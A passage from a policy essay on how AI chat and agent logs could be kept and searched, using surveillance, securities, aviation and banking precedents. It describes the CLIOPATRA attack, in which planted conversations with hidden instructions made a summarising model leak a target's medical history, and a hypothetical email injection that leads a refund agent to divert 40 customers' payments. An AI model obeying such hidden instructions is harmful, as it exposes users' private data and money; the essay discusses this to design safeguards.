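According to a *New York Times* report that Scott quotes, the Pentagon specifically wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and browsing, and Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record might reveal little, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life,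 an ability that Amodei argued the law had not caught up with.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no contractual limit was needed because law and policy already banned mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security replied that this depends on what counts as surveillance. If the government's definition excludes data it buys, both sides can support a ban on mass surveillance while disagreeing about whether the Pentagon may use AI to profile millions of people. A logging law could have the same problem if it banned "surveillance" without saying which searches that covers.

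The Pentagon also disputed who should decide. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The accusation reflects a serious objection: voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, but said Anthropic could not in good conscience remove the two limits.

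In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the conflicting rulings that followed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

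On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute matters for the claim that records are safer with companies, although it was not about Anthropic's own logs and none of these accounts describes a demand for its customers' chats. A company protects its users only if it is willing to refuse the government and can withstand the consequences. Here the government was also a customer, and it imposed a heavy penalty on a company that refused its terms. A developer that depends on government contracts might be less willing to fight a broad request for logs.

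Anthropic's limits also allowed some surveillance of Americans. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Scott cites a *New Yorker* report suggesting that Anthropic would have accepted analysis of Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages. A company that resists one use may still permit another that its users would object to.

### Other precedents

#### The share-trading database

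The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders to buy and sell shares and options on American markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, required its creation in 2012 because trading had spread across many exchanges and no existing system could reliably follow an order from start to finish. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body run it, and they told the SEC in July 2024 that it was fully operational.

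Like the NSA's phone collection, the Consolidated Audit Trail covers people who are not suspected of anything. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the system was expected to collect more than 58 billion records a day under the plan approved in 2016, and the actual volume has been significantly higher. The SEC had estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million.

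The SEC has reduced the personal data that the database collects over time. The original plan included customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to leave these out and keep only names, addresses and birth years. In February 2025 it dropped those too for most American individuals. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (13 January 2026) extended the change to foreign customers and companies, and required the deletion of personal data already in the system.

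Regulators can still follow a customer's trades through a code:

1. A broker's software converts the customer's Social Security or taxpayer number into a temporary code.
2. The broker sends the temporary code, but not the number, to a separate part of the system.
3. That part converts it again into a permanent customer code, which the broker never sees.
4. Regulators use the permanent code to follow the same customer across brokers and exchanges.
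5. If they need a name, they ask a broker that holds one of the customer's accounts.

The SEC concluded that keeping names in the database was no longer worth the risk, because attackers had become more sophisticated and regulators could get the names from brokers fairly efficiently. The industry had pressed for this change, and SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms, said it had raised strong concerns for a decade.

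This history is evidence that not every large store of records becomes more intrusive. It also shows how slowly a government may correct a design. More than nine years passed between approval of the plan and the order to delete the names, even though the critics included wealthy firms with lawyers and a direct financial interest, which were better organised than chatbot users are.

The closest match among AI logs is the record of a business agent's actions. A refund or payment has a time, an amount and an account, so a company can replace the customer's name with a code and keep most of the record's value. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an AI incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of separate applications. Shared codes could help an investigator follow an agent's action from one organization to another, much as regulators follow an order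 between exchanges.

The method works poorly for chats, because people identify themselves in what they write. The purposes also overlap only partly. The SEC uses the database to monitor markets, but it also wanted to identify customers behind possibly illegal trades, so this is an example of watching users as well as companies.

#### Flight recorders

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both run on every flight, without anyone suspecting the crew. After an accident, investigators use the recordings to find out what the aircraft and its pilots did. An AI agent's log has a similar purpose, and the voice recorder also captures content.

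Cockpit voice recorders differ in the limits placed on them. Many keep only the last two hours of sound and overwrite the rest, although newer rules require 25 hours. US law forbids accident investigators from releasing the sound recording to the public and restricts its use in lawsuits. Under federal regulations, the aviation regulator does not use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. These rules protect crews' privacy and make it easier for them to accept recording.

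Flight recorders are the best precedent for internal deployment. They record a small number of professionals who know they are being recorded, in a setting where a failure could harm many others. A rule for AI developers similar to those for flight recorders might let investigators read an engineer's exchanges with a model but stop managers from using them in a pay review.

Cockpit recorders are a poor precedent for consumer chats because they are in the cockpit, not the cabin. A law requiring all chats to be kept would be more like recording every passenger's conversation in case one turned out to be relevant. Investigators also know to recover the recorder because a crash is usually obvious at once, whereas harm from an AI system may emerge months later, when a short recording would no longer exist.

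#### Bank reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must keep certain customer records, generally for five years. They must also report cash transactions above $10,000 and activity they consider suspicious. The reports go to a bureau of the Treasury, which lets police and other agencies search them. A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported their activity as suspicious.

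Banks, like AI companies, hold detailed records of ordinary people's lives and watch for misuse of their own services. The Supreme Court's *Miller* decision concerned records that the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep. The Court held that the customer had no constitutional protection for those records, even though he could not have chosen a bank that kept none. If courts applied the same reasoning to chats, a law requiring companies to keep them would create records that the third-party doctrine leaves without constitutional protection. *Chatrie* makes that outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

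Bank reports, unlike AI logs, have a partly objective trigger. Anyone can check whether a cash deposit exceeds $10,000, but no numerical threshold separates a crime novelist's questions from an attacker's. Even the $10,000 threshold became less selective, because the government did not raise it with inflation for decades and its real value fell substantially.

The suspicious-activity reports are closer to what some people might want after Tumbler Ridge, which is a duty on AI companies to tell the police about dangerous users. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a criminal, but little if it reports an innocent customer, so it has a reason to report doubtful cases. An AI company under the same pressure would have a reason to send the police many of the million false alarms in the earlier example. Neither the EU's logging rules nor the FRONTIER Act contains a general duty to report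 suspicious users. Adding one would turn a system for checking AI developers into one for watching their users.

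## Which safeguards from the surveillance record would work for AI logs?

Three safeguards would work for AI logs: leaving the logs with the developer, deleting most of the text early, and recording every search in a form nobody can secretly alter. Each needs software to enforce it. Outside approval suits requests about particular people. Bans on other uses work only if someone can enforce them. Automated summaries and random samples can show how people use an AI system, but they rarely explain a single accident.

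### Leaving the records with the company

The United States tried company storage from November 2015 until early 2019. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept their own call records, and the NSA obtained only those connected to a suspect:

1. The government asked the FISA court to approve a phone number or other identifier, giving reasonable grounds to suspect a link to international terrorism.
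2. The companies sent the NSA records of that number's calls (the first hop).
3. The NSA sent back the numbers it had found, and the companies supplied those numbers' calls too (the second hop).
4. The companies kept sending new records until the order expired, after at most 180 days.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the totals in its annual transparency reports.

| Year | Targets | Call records the NSA received |
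|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

These totals include duplicates, since two companies could each report the same call. But the 2018 records contained about 19 million different phone numbers, or roughly 1.8 million per target. So the NSA received records of a great many people under no suspicion, even without a bulk copy. A request for one AI user's account would not bring in other people's records on this scale unless the law also let investigators follow links, for example from one agent to every agent it had exchanged messages with.

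The Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from these records. The programme cost about $100 million, or nearly $7 million per report. The FBI already had the information in 11 of the reports and received the information in two more by other means. One of the remaining two led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to the programme's one significant investigation.

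The data also contained errors. NSA analysts noticed irregularities in data from phone companies, including records that the agency had no authority to receive. Some companies had returned wrong numbers at the first hop, and the NSA had then used those numbers to request more records. It could not separate the good records from the bad, so on 23 May 2018 it began deleting every call record it had obtained under the Act since 2015 (NSA, 2018). PBS reported that David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, saw this as a failure of the programme.

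A company sent unauthorised records again that October. The NSA stopped the programme early in 2019, after weighing its intelligence value against the cost and the repeated problems with the data. The legal power lapsed in March 2020.

Phone companies had designed their records for billing, and the errors arose when the companies adapted those records for intelligence. AI developers also design logs for their own needs, so fields and formats differ from one developer to another. A regulator could reduce the risk of similar errors by setting a common format and testing each company's system with invented records before making a real request.

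Unlike the phone companies, an AI developer may itself be under investigation, which is a harder problem. If the developer runs the search, it decides what counts as a match, as OpenAI proposed to do in the copyright case. An inspector could instead run the search on the developer's premises. Investigators would still work somewhat more slowly, and they would have to visit each company whose services an agent had used.

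### Approval before each search

Outside approval requires someone independent of the investigation to read the reasons for a search before it happens. The FBI's experience suggests that even approval by its own lawyers can stop careless mass searches. But the approver sees only what the applicant discloses, so the FISA court kept renewing the phone programme without knowing how the alert list worked.

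Requiring approval only for the initial targets is also too weak a safeguard. The FISA court approved the targets in 2018, yet the NSA collected 434 million records because nobody capped the results. An order for AI logs could specify the accounts, dates and types of record, and require a new application before investigators open another customer's account.

Requiring a judge to approve each search would slow down an accident investigator, who may not know at first which conversations matter. A judge could instead approve access to everything connected with one incident. In an emergency, investigators could search first and seek approval afterwards. The 2015 law allowed this if the government applied to the court within seven days.

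A routine audit has no suspect, so inspectors have no grounds for choosing one account over another. The approver could instead check how many logs the inspectors plan to open, how they will choose them, and what information they may take off-site.

### Bans on other uses

A ban on secondary use limits what officials may do with logs they already hold. The DEA's promise to use its phone records only for drug enforcement failed because no outsider could enforce it. A statute could do better by barring courts from admitting evidence obtained in breach of the ban and by letting affected people sue.

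A ban on civil litigants' access would have to cover logs the developer keeps for its own purposes as well as those it keeps because the law requires it. If the developer normally kept chats for 30 days, a ban as narrow as Australia's would leave each chat open to civil litigants for that long.

A strict ban also has drawbacks. An inspector checking a safety filter might find evidence of an unrelated murder plan, so legislators would probably allow disclosure to prevent a death. If they extended the exception to all serious crime, police could use the regulator's access to avoid getting a warrant. A user suing a chatbot company over harmful advice would need another exception to obtain her own conversations.

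### Can software replace a store of old records?

After Snowden's disclosures, President Obama asked whether software could let intelligence agencies collect information about specific targets instead of collecting in bulk. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection when agencies identify a new target and need information about past events.

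This finding was technical and did not endorse bulk collection. The National Research Council left it to policymakers to decide whether more privacy was worth the lost information, and said its finding did not conflict with the Oversight Board's view that the phone programme was unjustified. The Council's committee had seen only unclassified examples of three uses: contact chaining, keeping track of suspects who change phone numbers or email addresses, and sorting a list of identifiers by urgency.

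It identified some partial substitutes. Agencies could use companies' records, if the companies kept them long enough and could supply them quickly. Agencies could also start collecting as soon as they identified a new target, which helps only if past events are followed by similar ones.

People investigating AI faults have an advantage over people investigating phone calls, which cannot be rerun, because software faults often recur. If an agent mishandles a certain kind of refund, its developer can turn on full logging and wait for the next such refund, or give the same model version the same request again. But a rerun requires the original inputs, and it cannot reveal what a particular person asked a chatbot months ago.

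#### Keeping different records for different times

*Tiered retention* means keeping some records longer than others, according to their sensitivity and likely value. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records *from* a system, which show what it did, and records *about* it, such as test results, approvals and model specifications. Records about a system usually contain little information about its users, so a developer could keep them for years with little harm to privacy.

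Records of system changes can be enough to explain some failures. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator could find such a change in a dated history of system prompts without reading anyone's chats.

Early deletion of the text protects it from thieves, litigants and officials alike, and the cost falls on investigations that start late.

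### A record of every search

The National Research Council was more optimistic about using software to control searches. It described a design with three parts:

- **Isolation.** The stored data sit behind a barrier, and the only way through is to submit a query.
- **A guard program.** It checks each query against the rules, then allows or blocks it.
- **A protected audit log.** The guard records every query and result in a separate log that users of the data cannot alter.

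A company could make such a log *tamper-evident*, so that any change shows, by using a hash function. This turns text of any length into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. The code for each entry *i* covers both that entry and the previous code:

code(*i*) = H(entry(*i*), code(*i* − 1))

Each entry in the search log has a code calculated from the entries before it. If an employee reads a stranger's chat and then deletes the record of that search, the later codes no longer match. The employee could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest code to an outside body every night. A rewritten log would then no longer match the code held by the outside body.

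This method proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but it cannot reveal a search that the system never recorded. The FBI's participants filter, for example, left no log entries. Isolation addresses that gap by making the guard the only route to the data, even for system administrators such as Snowden, who normally have other routes.

The rules also have to be written in a form that automated controls can apply. The National Research Council found conflicting definitions in the existing surveillance rules and advised basing automated controls on consistent definitions that do not depend on a particular technology. A law on AI logs could avoid a dispute like the one over the FBI's filter by defining a search to include filtering, sorting, and asking a model to summarise what it finds.

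Investigators lose very little evidence under this safeguard. Their main risk is that the search log reveals whom they are investigating, so an outside body should hold the full log when the developer or one of its employees is under suspicion. The public could also benefit, because outsiders can inspect the guard's code without seeing any of the stored data. The NSA's manual audits were thorough but expensive, and the public had to rely on the agency's account of them.

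### Summaries that hide individual chats

Some questions about AI use do not require anyone to read a conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in how people use Claude. It works as follows:

1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
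3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A privacy test on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern visible only across many conversations.

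Clio hides the details of individual cases, which an accident investigator needs most. Anthropic says it never analyses the behaviour of a specific person or customer. An investigator might learn that people often ask for help with refund software, but not why one agent paid the wrong person. Clio also discards small groups, so it could drop a rare and dangerous request. The published results excluded business customers, so they would have missed the shop's agent.

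#### Outside researchers and a new attack

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude use and commissioned an additional privacy audit of the data they received. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's consumer app. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, studied a similar number from the coding tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic, its staff ran the analyses and reviewed every group before sharing the results. The researchers therefore still depended on the company for their results, even though they designed the studies.

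The privacy protection is also less secure than the first tests suggested. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran on their own computers. The attacker, who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations resembling the target's so that the system would group them together. Instructions hidden in the planted conversations led the model to reveal the target's details in the summary. The attack revealed the medical history in the target's chat in up to 65 percent of cases, and it was almost never wrong when it produced an answer.

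The target chats were invented, and the attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations at once. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. The outside auditors of its 2026 pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider researchers, or people they know, who might plant conversations. Attackers would have a similar opportunity if a regulator published summaries on a known schedule.

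*Urania* (2025) describes a summarising system with a formal guarantee called *differential privacy*. The guarantee compares two collections of chats, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record. For any possible set of results *S*, the system *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including one record can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely. The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model's judgement about what is private. But if removing a chat barely changes the output, the output cannot tell an investigator much about that chat. The limitation follows from the guarantee itself, so better engineering will not remove it.

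### Samples

A random sample limits how many people's chats an inspector can see, and it works well for common events. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 percent.

If that percentage applied to the whole sample, it would represent only five conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.0006 and 0.005 percent. The sample shows that such requests were rare, but it is a poor basis for judging whether they had doubled since the previous month.

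Detecting rarer events takes much larger samples. An inspector needs a sample of roughly 3 divided by the event's rate to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. For something that happens once in a million conversations, that means about three million conversations. A sample is even less useful for investigating a known incident, since a sample of one conversation in a thousand has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the conversation in question.

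### Sealed hardware and unreadable chats

Some computer chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before anyone sends data, the chip produces a signed code that identifies the program, so an outsider can check that nobody has replaced it.

A regulator might approve a program that counts failed safety checks in the logs and releases the total. The developer could encrypt the logs so that only this program, running on a sealed chip, can open them, and neither the regulator nor the developer's staff could read the chats. This would implement the National Research Council's guard in hardware. The protection is not absolute, however, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed chips.

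Investigators could ask only the questions that the approved program was written to answer. That works for a routine audit but less well for an accident investigation, where investigators often learn what to ask by reading the log. They could get a new program approved for each question, but that would take time, and the answers to a series of narrow questions could eventually reveal most of a conversation.

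Other designs keep readable chats away from the developer. A model can run on the user's own device, or a service can encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user holds. A thief or an official who obtained the developer's files would find no readable text. An investigator would need the user's device, key or cooperation, which is a serious obstacle if the user is the suspect. A user who is the victim may be willing to hand over the conversation, but investigators would find it much harder to identify other victims.

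Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced another option for businesses, a system that keeps the data for detecting misuse in cloud storage controlled by the customer. The company presented it as a way to combine the privacy of zero data retention with monitoring for misuse, including the use of stolen passwords, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Some software must still read the data to detect misuse, so the data is less private than a chat that only its author can open.

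If the shop controls its own agent's log, the main change for an investigator is that a regulator must get the log from the shop instead of the developer. That could help if the developer has something to hide, but if the shop caused the harm, it would control the evidence against itself. A legal duty to preserve records after an incident would therefore have to cover customers such as the shop as well as developers.

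### A harm discovered after 90 days

Suppose the shop in the earlier examples receives an email from an attacker, with hidden instructions that lead its refund agent to replace 40 customers' bank details with the attacker's. The attacker receives those customers' refunds for weeks, and the shop discovers the fraud on day 90. An investigator wants to know why the agent followed the instructions, which customers lost money and whether the attacker targeted other shops.

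Compare three rules for the developer that holds the logs:

- **30-day deletion.** It deletes every log after 30 days.
- **Six months of full logs.** It keeps everything for 183 days.
- **Tiered retention.** It keeps full logs for 30 days. For six months it keeps metadata and tool actions from every session, and full logs of sessions in which an agent took a listed high-risk action, such as changing bank details.

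| Evidence on day 90 | 30-day deletion | Six months of full logs | Tiered retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email as the agent received it | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| The agent's reasoning trace | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| The change of bank details | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| The misdirected refunds | Only since day 60 | All | All |
| The same email sent to other shops | Only since day 60 | All | Older copies only if the agent took a listed action |
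| Unrelated customers' conversations | 30 days' worth | Six months' worth | 30 days' worth, plus any with a listed action |

If logs are deleted after 30 days, the investigator can see the recent payments but not what caused them. The shop's mailbox might still contain the email, and its bank would have records of the refunds. If the developer had kept the same model version and settings, the investigator could run the agent on the email again. A successful rerun would show that the email could trick the agent, but not that the agent had followed the same reasoning the first time.

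Keeping full logs for six months would preserve the whole episode and leave about three months to order further preservation. But the developer would hold roughly six times as much text as under 30-day deletion, nearly all of it about people with no connection to the fraud.

Tiered retention would do almost as well here with far less text. If 2 percent of sessions included a listed action, the developer would hold the equivalent of

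30 + (0.02 × 153) = about 33 days of full logs,

compared with 183 days under the six-month rule. The 2 percent is invented, and the saving would shrink if legislators kept adding actions to the list. Still, like the $10,000 threshold for bank reports, a change of bank details is a fact that an auditor can check.

The result would be different if the harm came only from what a chatbot said. Suppose a chatbot wrongly advises a woman to stop taking a medicine, and 90 days later her family connects the advice to her illness. The chatbot took no listed action, so tiered retention would leave only metadata unless a safety classifier or an early complaint had led the developer to keep the conversation. Keeping full logs for six months would preserve the advice, but it would also mean storing everyone else's medical questions.

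The company might happen to have kept the chat under its own policy, for example if the user had agreed to training and so to the five-year storage in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). A legislator could require developers to keep a random 1 percent of ordinary chats for six months, which would add only about a day and a half's worth of text. That would help a regulator estimate how often the chatbot gives such advice, but this conversation would have a 99 percent chance of being gone.
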